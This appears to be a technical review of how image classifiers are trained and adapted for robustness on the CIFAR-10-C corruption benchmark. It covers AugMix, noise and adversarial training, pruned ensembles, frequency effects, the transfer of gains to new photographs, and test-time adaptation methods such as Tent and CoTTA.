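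The size of the pixel change is a poor guide to how much a corruption lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested three classifiers built on CLIP, using ImageNet pictures with ten kinds of corruption. At severity 5, fog changed the pixels slightly more than Gaussian noise did, with a PSNR of 12.2 against 13.4. Yet noise lowered every classifier's accuracy more than any other corruption did, to between 5% and 9%. The experiment used larger pictures and much stronger noise than CIFAR-10-C, so these accuracies do not apply to CIFAR-10-C, but the same kind of change did the most harm in the wave experiment.

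### The rule against training on the test corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles types of image corruption it was not trained on. People can usually recognise objects through a photo filter they have never seen, but a network trained on all 15 corruptions could score well on them and still fail on a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, in which training networks on one type of blur was not enough for them to handle other types.

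"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on the test corruptions and asks researchers to state clearly whether they have done so. Researchers may train with cropping, mirroring and distortions that are not in the test. They can use the four extra corruptions to compare settings without looking at the test results.

The rule permits some distortions that are nearly the same as those in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly allow uniform noise, in which every value in a fixed range is equally likely. It looks much like Gaussian noise, so a network that has learned to ignore one may well cope better with the other. The extra corruptions also resemble some of those in the test. Speckle noise, like shot noise, is stronger in bright areas, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, so a model tuned on them has had some indirect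 preparation for the test.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues were stricter in *AugMix*. They trained without noise, blur, or changes to contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness. They also excluded Cutout, although none of the 15 corruptions blanks out a square. When they compared their method with AutoAugment, they removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment as well. Otherwise, the AutoAugment models would have been trained on some of the test corruptions, making the comparison unfair.

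## Which training methods raise the CIFAR-10-C score, and do the gains carry over?

AugMix, which alters the training images, cut a Wide ResNet's average error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 11.2% in 2019. Training on images with added noise or small adversarial changes also helps, as does pruning the network. The best networks on the RobustBench leaderboard label 92.78% of the distorted images correctly. Part of the gain carries over to other artificial distortions, mostly those that resemble the altered training images. On ImageNet, very little of the gain carries over to new photographs.

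### AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to produce training images that vary a lot but stay recognisable. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It draws three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. It applies each chain to a fresh copy of the picture and averages the three results, using random weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that add up to 1.
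3. It blends this average with the original picture $x$, using another random weight $m$:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

4. It repeats the whole process to get a second altered version.

If $m$ is 0.4 and the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final picture and the three chains make up 30%, 18% and 12%. Several operations in a row can distort a picture beyond recognition, and blending in the original counteracts this.

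The second part of AugMix is a consistency loss, a penalty for giving different answers to different versions of one picture. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the two altered versions, and $M$ their average. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_0\|M] + \text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

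The first term is the usual classification loss for the label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term uses only the original image, so the altered versions affect training only through the penalty for inconsistent predictions.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately on a Wide ResNet:

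| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without consistency loss | 13.1% |
| AugMix (mixed chains and consistency loss) | 11.2% |

Random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points. More mixing does not always help. Adding Mixup, which blends two different training pictures, raised the error to 13.3%.

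Across four network designs, AugMix reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, while the average clean error barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.1%. Cutout and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lowered the clean error slightly but raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to just over 30%.

### Training on noise

A simpler approach is to add Gaussian noise to the training images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, compared it with other methods, all on a ResNet-18. The adversarial methods in the table are explained below.

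| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 57.9% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 75.8% |
| Adversarial, changes to pixels | 93.6% | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Adversarial, changes inside the network (RLAT) | 93.1% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 82.1% |
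| AugMix with RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 83.3% |

Adding noise to only half the images works better because a network can overfit to one strength of noise. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on every image. Its loss was lowest on test images with almost exactly that much noise, and higher on both cleaner and noisier ones. The reason lies in the geometry of images with 3,072 colour values. Random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always moves such an image by a distance close to

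$$\sigma\sqrt{3072}$$

which is about 2.8 for $\sigma = 0.05$. The training images therefore all lie at about the same distance from the originals, and nothing in the training controls how the network behaves closer in. Leaving half the images clean mostly solves this.

The noise results are not a fair test of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because the half-noise network trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same level CIFAR-10-C uses at severity 5. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the average would not solve this, because the training also raised accuracy on shot noise from 60.1% to 91.2% and on impulse noise from 51.4% to 87.3%.

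### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the most harmful small change to each image instead of a random one. For each training image $x$, the program looks for the change $\delta$ within a size limit $\varepsilon$ that most increases the loss, and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

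Adversarial training can raise accuracy on CIFAR-10-C if the perturbations are kept small, though many researchers believed it did not help with common corruptions. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, adversarially trained networks had an average error of 27.2% on CIFAR-10-C, barely better than the 29.0% of standard training, and their error on clean images more than tripled, to 17.3%. Kireev and colleagues tested different limits on the size of the perturbations. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255, the usual limit in research on attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly below standard training. With a limit of 1/255, it was 82.7%. Their best result, the 83.4% in the table, came from limiting the total $\ell_2$ distance to 0.1.

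Surprisingly, such tiny changes help even though the mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by about 2.2, more than twenty times the limit. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the training moves the boundary between classes further from each image. An attacker changes an image in the direction where the boundary is nearest, and moving the boundary away in that direction tends to move it away in random directions too.

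RLAT, an extension of the method, also changes the outputs of layers inside the network. These outputs describe larger features of the picture, so a small change to them can correspond to a large change in the pixels. Adding RLAT to AugMix raised accuracy only slightly, from 88.6% to 89.6%, though RLAT's own results varied by only about 0.2 points between training runs.

Kireev and colleagues chose their settings by the score on the 15 test corruptions, as many earlier papers had done. When they chose again for the adversarial methods using the four extra corruptions, they got the same size limits on CIFAR-10. They had few settings to choose from, so choosing them on the test corruptions probably inflated the scores very little.

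### Pruned networks and the leaderboard

Pruning removes most of a network's weights to save memory. Earlier studies had found that pruned networks keep their clean accuracy but do worse on corrupted images. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the loss depends on the pruning method. Networks pruned once after training, or gradually during it, did become less robust. But when the researchers trained a network fully, then repeatedly removed some weights, restarted the learning-rate schedule and retrained until few weights were left, both clean accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C improved moderately. They do not know why some pruning methods help and others do not.

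Because pruned networks are small, several fit in the memory of one ordinary network. Diffenderfer and colleagues combined six pruned networks, three trained with AugMix and three with Gaussian noise. A program compares the fine detail in a batch of 100 test images with that in the two kinds of training images, then uses the three networks trained on the more similar kind. The ensemble reached 96.8% on clean images and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C. In ensembles of two networks, this selection step scored one to two points higher than averaging the networks' answers.

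The ensemble's score is hard to compare with others because half of its networks trained on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, and its selection step uses information from the test images. A single pruned network trained only with AugMix avoids both problems and still scored 91.24%. Diffenderfer and colleagues compare it with an unpruned ResNeXt that scored over two points less, but the pruned network was larger than the ResNeXt before pruning, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

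RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. These are some of its entries as of August 2025:

| Entry | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 2021 | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| NoisyMix, which combines augmentation with added noise | 2022 | 96.73% | 92.78% |
| Adversarial augmentations (indirectly uses extra data) | 2021 | 94.93% | 92.17% |
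| Single pruned network with AugMix | 2021 | 96.66% | 90.94% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix and RLAT | 2021 | 94.75% | 89.60% |
| ResNeXt with AugMix | 2020 | 95.83% | 89.09% |
| Wide ResNet, standard training | – | 94.78% | 73.46% |

The two leaders make about a quarter as many errors on CIFAR-10-C as the standard network. The leaderboard includes a warning that Kireev and colleagues' noise-trained network encountered one of the test corruptions during training, but no such warning for the pruned ensemble.

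The newest entries in this ranking date from 2022, and all of them are convolutional networks. It includes none of the large pretrained models that reach about 98% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so 92.78% may not be the limit for current models. Kireev and colleagues cite early evidence that CLIP's pretraining substantially improves robustness to common corruptions. Such a model would be hard to rank fairly, because photographs from the web already include fog, blur and JPEG compression. Researchers can be sure they are following the rule against training on the test corruptions only if they know what their training images contain.

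### Why noise training hurts on fog

Noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast even though it raises the average. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain these losses by frequency. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad, smooth areas and high frequencies for fine detail. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of picture $X$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only fine detail, the share of a corruption that affects fine detail is

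$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

This share is high for noise and low for fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues propose that training with noise makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes. The network then handles noise better, but it relies more on the broad shapes that fog and low contrast alter.

They tested this explanation by placing a filter in front of a network to remove fine detail from every picture. If it is right, the filter should have effects similar to those of noise training, even though the network never trains on noise.

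| Corruption | Standard | Noise training | Filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 60% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 83% | 86% |

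The filter reproduced the pattern, with gains on noise and losses on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues also found that accuracy on fog fell, from 86.7% to 54.1%, as they raised the limit on perturbation size in adversarial training from 0.01 to 1.

The explanation fits blur less well. Noise training helped a lot with glass blur, but glass blur also swaps pixels at random, which makes it resemble noise. Accuracy fell slightly on defocus and motion blur. Kireev and colleagues found the same when they added noise to every training image, but when they added it to only half the images, accuracy on both kinds of blur rose by about three points. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from training without clean images.

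It also fails to predict what happens when networks train on low-frequency noise. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They argue that most of the information in natural images is in the low frequencies, so a network can do without fine detail much more easily than without broad shapes. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that such noise destroys the natural statistics of the image.

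Because of the losses on fog and contrast, noise training and adversarial training look worse by mean corruption error than by average accuracy. Noise training raised average accuracy by six points, but mean corruption error, with the standard network as the baseline, improved only from 100 to 98. The standard network makes few errors on fog, so an increase in error from 10% to 28% counts heavily after division by the baseline. Adversarial training raised average accuracy to 81% but worsened mean corruption error to 108. Yin and colleagues' 15 corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost, so their averages are not exactly comparable with others.

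AutoAugment avoided most of these losses, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations. It did worse than standard training only on pixelation. Yin and colleagues concluded that more varied training images give more general robustness. AugMix's results fit this conclusion, since it improved accuracy on every corruption at every severity.

### Corruptions unlike the old ones

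AugMix uses none of the 15 test corruptions in training, but some of its operations have similar effects. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something much like motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied how much these similarities matter.

They first needed a way to measure likeness. They described each transformation $t$ by how much, on average, it changes the features that a trained network computes from a picture, and called the result $f(t)$. The distance between a training method and a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the average example of the corruption to the closest of many random examples $a$ of the method's operations:

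$$d = \min_{a}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

They use the closest example because a network can learn from rare cases. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine common image augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks tended to make fewer errors when the distance between their augmented training images and the corrupted images was smaller (a rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the exceptions.

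If the gains come from training images that resemble the test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like the originals, adjusting the strengths so that a network with standard training was equally accurate on both sets. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at the special training methods' results. Patch Gaussian, in the table, adds noise to a random square of each training image.

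| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on the new corruptions | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.0% | 27.1% | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 80% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 70% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 33% |

All three methods still beat standard training on the new corruptions, but Patch Gaussian falls behind AutoAugment, which it beat on the old ones.

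Even the remaining third of Patch Gaussian's gain depends on a single corruption, blue noise sample. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption resembles impulse noise and that their distance measure may not have captured the similarity. On the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian's average error is 25.5%, compared with 25.4% for standard training. AugMix's error on those nine is still much lower, at 16.7%.

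A check on ImageNet suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder for all robust networks. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from their design or from extra data, and they did not do consistently worse on the ImageNet version of the new set.

For each corruption, Yin and colleagues trained a network on all the others they could generate and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, presumably because the training data still included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

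Mintun and colleagues argue that researchers should hold out a group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test, as they already hold out images. The four extra corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are a poor substitute because they resemble the main 15. RobustBench responded to the same concern in 2022 by adding a second set of corruptions to its ImageNet leaderboard, commenting that existing models "may have overfitted to ImageNet-C".

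### Corruptions that count more than once

The 15 corruptions also resemble one another, so an average over them can reward one ability several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training one network on corruption 1, a second on corruption 2 and a third on clean images. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of network $m$ on corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, with $s$ for the network trained on clean images. The overlap between the two corruptions is

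$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{s}}+\frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose training on corruption 2 raises the score on corruption 2 from 0.50 to 0.90, and training on corruption 1 raises it to 0.74. The first fraction is then 0.24/0.40, or 0.6, so training on corruption 1 gives 60% of the benefit of training on corruption 2. If the second fraction is 0.4, the overlap is 0.5. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

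Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlaps for the ImageNet versions of the 15 corruptions. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly with each other, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly. They divided the corruptions into the eight with the most overlap (all the noise and blur, plus pixelation) and the remaining seven. AugMix lowered the corruption error by 15 points on the first group and 8 on the second. A method that trains on specially generated noise lowered it by 21 and 5 points.

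The CIFAR-10-C average counts three kinds of noise as separate corruptions, which favors training methods that help against noise. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, RLAT raised average accuracy by 9.5 points, and two-thirds of that gain came from the three noise corruptions. If noise counted as one corruption, the gain would be about 6 points. RLAT also lowered accuracy on contrast from 76.4% to 62.6%, but contrast counts as only one corruption in the average.

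Overlap gives some abilities extra weight because they count several times. This would be harmless if those abilities were also the most important, but Laugros and colleagues see no reason why blur should matter more than brightness.

The 15 corruptions leave out some common problems. Laugros and colleagues covered the edges of a picture with a plain border, or part of it with a plain square, and neither change overlapped with any of the 15. Three of the four robust networks they tested did worse on both than a network with standard training. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better than the standard network with the border and equally well with the square.

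### From corruptions to new photographs

The main evidence on natural shifts comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Because more accurate models generally do better on every test set, they compared effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's score on the original test predicts. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-v2, Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet. Each therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

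No single corruption reliably predicted robustness on new photographs either. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but models trained on them gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs. Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main exception, but it helped only a little. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-v2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, showed no improvement.

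The results are more mixed for other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through an altered neural network. The model did 11.2 points better than expected on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. But in Kireev and colleagues' experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, AugMix without its consistency loss raised accuracy on corruptions from 47.5% to 52.3% and lowered it on ImageNet-R from 33.2% to 31.5%. They also cite a study in which training against artificial blur helped with real blur in photographs.

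Mintun and colleagues suggest that these results conflict because whether robustness carries over to real pictures depends on how closely they resemble the distortions used in training. If so, methods that raise the CIFAR-10-C score should do little for CIFAR-10.1, whose pictures were not chosen to be noisier or foggier than CIFAR-10's.

The CIFAR results are consistent with this but indirect. Adding Cutout to a Wide ResNet raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 2.2 points in Recht and colleagues' tests, while in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests it lowered a smaller Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 26.9% to 26.8%. A method can therefore help with new photographs without helping with corruptions. AugMix, which helps with corruptions, improved the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy by just 0.3 points. Recht and colleagues observed a gain of about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 for each point of clean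 accuracy. At that rate, AugMix would add half a point on CIFAR-10.1, too little to detect reliably with 2,000 images. A direct test would train several pairs of networks, with and without AugMix, and check whether AugMix raises accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 by more than the gain in clean accuracy predicts.

Robustness to corruptions can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy on new photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich call it essential for safety-critical systems. Taori and colleagues also warn against using their results as a reason to stop studying corruptions. A classifier on a vehicle, for example, has to work in fog, although noise training would be a poor way to prepare it for that.

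## What changes when a classifier may adapt to the test images?

Networks with ordinary training mislabel about 41% to 44% of CIFAR-10-C images at severity 5. When they adapt to those images without using the labels, their error falls to between 14% and 22%. This gain depends on the order of the images. When images of the same class arrive close together, several popular adaptation methods do far worse than leaving the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10.1, adaptation has helped only slightly.

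Test-time adaptation means updating a trained model on the unlabelled test images during the test. AugMix and similar training methods have to prepare a network for corruptions it has never seen, whereas an adapting network can adjust to the corruption in the test images. CIFAR-10-C suits this research because each corruption comes with 10,000 images at a known strength, which gives a network plenty to learn from, and because ordinary networks do badly enough to leave room for improvement. Many papers also start from the same standard Wide ResNet from RobustBench.

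### Recomputing batch normalisation statistics

The simplest method changes only the batch normalisation layers, which keep the outputs of a network's filters on a steady scale. All the outputs of one filter form a channel. For an output $f$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the layer calculates

$$\text{BN}(f)=\gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of images. During an ordinary test, it uses averages stored from training. The adaptation method recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch of test images.

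This helps when a corruption affects all the images in a similar way. Suppose it turns every output $f$ of a channel into $af+b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so recomputed statistics cancel the corruption:

$$\frac{(af+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, suppose a channel's outputs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training, and fog halves every output and adds 3. An output of 14, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 10. Normalizing it with the stored statistics gives 0, the value for an average output. Normalizing it with the new statistics (mean 8, standard deviation 2) gives 1, the same value as without fog.

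Real corruptions fit this pattern to different degrees. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested the method on the RobustBench Wide ResNet at severity 5. The network's error fell from 46.7% to 12.6% on low contrast, which is close to a shared change of scale, and from 72.3% to 28.1% on Gaussian noise. Noise also hides different details in each image, which no shared rescaling can restore.

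### Tent and test-time training

Tent, short for test entropy, recomputes the statistics and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, use the entropy of the network's predictions as a substitute for the missing labels. If the network gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class gets all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. For each batch, Tent makes its predictions, calculates their average entropy and changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower it, which affects predictions from the next batch onward. $\gamma$ and $\beta$ make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and Tent leaves the rest as they were after training.

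Entropy is a reasonable guide to accuracy because confident predictions are more often correct, but confident mistakes also have low entropy. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues encountered this problem with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, where Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Test-time training trains a network on a second task that needs no human labels. Yu Sun and five co-authors introduced it in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. In their version, the network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. During training, it learns this task alongside classification, and the two tasks share early layers. At test time, it takes ten small training steps on the rotation task with altered copies of a single test picture, classifies that picture and discards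 the updates to its weights. An online version takes one step per picture and keeps the updates.

Practice at rotation helps classification only if the two tasks pull the shared layers in similar directions. Sun and colleagues express this with the gradients of the classification loss $l_m$ and the rotation loss $l_s$:

$$\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle>0$$

For convex models, a small enough step on the rotation task provably lowers the classification loss if the product is clearly above zero. The network tested is not convex, but over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, this product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in error. The rotation task also has to be meaningful. In a test on video frames, the method raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on airplanes. Black margins revealed the rotation in most airplane frames, and an airplane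 in the sky may have no obvious upright orientation.

### The three methods under one protocol

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues compared all three methods on a ResNet-26 at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | What changes at test time | Needs special training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | No | 40.8% |
| Test-time training | The shared layers | Yes | 17.5% |
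| Recomputed statistics | Means and variances | No | 17.3% |
| Tent | Means, variances, scales and shifts | No | 14.3% |

Recomputing the statistics accounts for 23.5 points of Tent's 26.5-point improvement. The methods in this comparison adapted to the test images before classifying them, which is easier than classifying them as they arrive. The online version of test-time training averaged about 20.4% in Sun and colleagues' own experiments, although their network also used a different kind of normalisation.

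Adaptation helps most with the strongest corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested the RobustBench Wide ResNet on all 75 conditions, using batches of 200 images and resetting the model before each condition.

| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Recomputed statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
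| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent did worse than no adaptation in six of the 75 conditions, and recomputing the statistics did worse in seven. These conditions were mild changes to brightness, fog, contrast and focus, on which the network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. At the mildest brightness change, recomputing the statistics lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and Tent lowered it by 1.1.

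Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested EATA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images. On average, it scored within 0.09 points of recomputed statistics, which suggests that it hardly updated the network. This is probably because they skipped any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to a running average of earlier ones. With ten equally common classes, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, to the average. The filter would therefore have rejected nearly every image, so the result is weak evidence of how EATA performs with a looser threshold.

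### Adaptation on CIFAR-10.1

Recomputing the statistics corrects almost nothing on CIFAR-10.1. Its photographs have no distortion in common, so the mean and variance of each channel should be close to their values on CIFAR-10. The test sets differ because people chose somewhat different photographs, and rescaling all of them in the same way can't make an awkwardly posed dog easier to recognise. The method could lower accuracy, as it did on mildly brightened pictures, because it replaces good statistics from the training set with a rough estimate from a small batch.

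Test-time training did slightly better than no adaptation on CIFAR-10.1. Sun and colleagues' ordinary network had an error of 17.4%. Adding the rotation task to training lowered it to 16.7%, and adapting to each test image lowered it to 15.9%, a net gain of 16 correct images out of 2,000. Adapting also lowered the error on the original test set by 0.2 points, so the gap between the two test sets only shrank from 8.6 to 8.0 points.

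The later method *TTTFlow* (2022) had similar trouble on CIFAR-10.1, where it was 1.75 points less accurate than the earlier TTT++. It adapts a network using a model of the network's internal features, but the paper's plots show very similar features for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so this kind of adaptation has little to correct. Recht and colleagues had tried to keep the shift between the two sets as small as possible, although the *TTTFlow* paper says CIFAR-10.1 was sampled to maximise it.

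### Separate corruptions or a continual stream

The early tests restored the original network before each new corruption. A deployed system may not know when the weather changes, so Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed a continual stream, in which the network goes through all 15 corruptions without a reset. They also introduced CoTTA, a method designed for such streams. These are their results for the Wide ResNet at severity 5:

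| Method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% |
| Recomputed statistics | 20.4% |
| Tent, reset before each corruption | 18.6% |
| CoTTA, never reset | 16.2% |

Tent's advantage over recomputed statistics can disappear when the model is not reset between corruptions. Without resets, Tent had a lower error on shot noise, the second corruption in the stream (20.6% against 26.1%), but a higher error on contrast, the twelfth (20.3% against 12.6%). Wang, Fink and colleagues attribute this to Tent reinforcing its own wrong predictions, so that errors accumulate from one corruption to the next.

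CoTTA trains the network on predictions from a slowly changing average of its past weights, which are steadier than predictions from the latest weights alone. When the original network has low confidence on an image, CoTTA also averages predictions over 32 altered copies of it. After each update, it resets a random 1% of the weights to their original values to keep the network from drifting too far. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) found that CoTTA does better in a continual stream, where the network isn't reset between corruptions, than when it adapts to each corruption separately. Tent does worse without the resets between corruptions.

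In another stream, each corruption rose gradually from severity 1 to 5 and fell again before the next began. The unadapted network had an error of 24.8%. Recomputing the statistics lowered it to 13.7% and CoTTA lowered it to 10.4%, but Tent raised it to 30.7%, even though the images were less corrupted on average.

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such decline in a continual stream of 256 batches. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise had risen from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. But their stream had only six corruptions and fewer batches than the usual stream, which has 150,000 images in 750 batches of 200, so Tent's errors had less time to build up.

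Progress on the standard stream has been slow since 2022. *ViDA* (2023) reported an error of 15.8%, 0.4 points below CoTTA's. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, warns that the corruptions always come in the same order, which methods can implicitly exploit. It recommends reading the results as performance under one controlled protocol, not as evidence of a general ability to adapt.

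### Batch size and class order

Small batches give unreliable statistics. In *MixNorm* (2021), Tent's error at severity 5 was 20.7% with batches of 32 images, 29.2% with batches of five and 90.0% with single images, which is no better than guessing. MixNorm's own method had an error of 21.9% at all three batch sizes. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) found only marginal improvements from batches larger than about 100 images. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, Tent was slightly less accurate with 512 images than with 128, perhaps because larger batches mean fewer updates.

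The order of the classes can matter even more. Most experiments shuffle the test images, but a camera in a car on a motorway records mostly other vehicles. If nearly every picture in a batch shows a ship, the batch average contains the features that ships share, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence that they are ships. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) compared shuffled images with streams in which images of a class tend to arrive together, using a ResNet-18 at severity 5.

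| Method | Error, shuffled | Error, classes clustered |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Recomputed statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

CoTTA ranks first on shuffled images but does far worse than no adaptation on clustered ones. Tent and recomputing the statistics also do worse than no adaptation on clustered images. LAME, which adjusts the output probabilities without changing the network, rises from last on shuffled images to second on clustered ones.

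NOTE, Gong and colleagues' own method, corrects the normalisation separately for each image and updates the network from a small memory balanced across the predicted classes. However, the network must be trained with NOTE's special normalisation layers from the start. Without any updates at test time, these layers lowered the error from 42.3% to 24.6%, so most of NOTE's advantage over the unadapted network comes from the change in network design.

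Newer papers vary these conditions more systematically. The UniTTA benchmark simulates 36 kinds of stream, according to *BoTTA* (2025), a later benchmark for small devices. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts to one image at a time and tests shuffled images and single-class blocks, each with and without resets. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) reports that its method, GOLD, beats the methods it was compared with on CIFAR-10-C at every batch size from 4 to 64, but recommends batches of at least 16 to 32 images.

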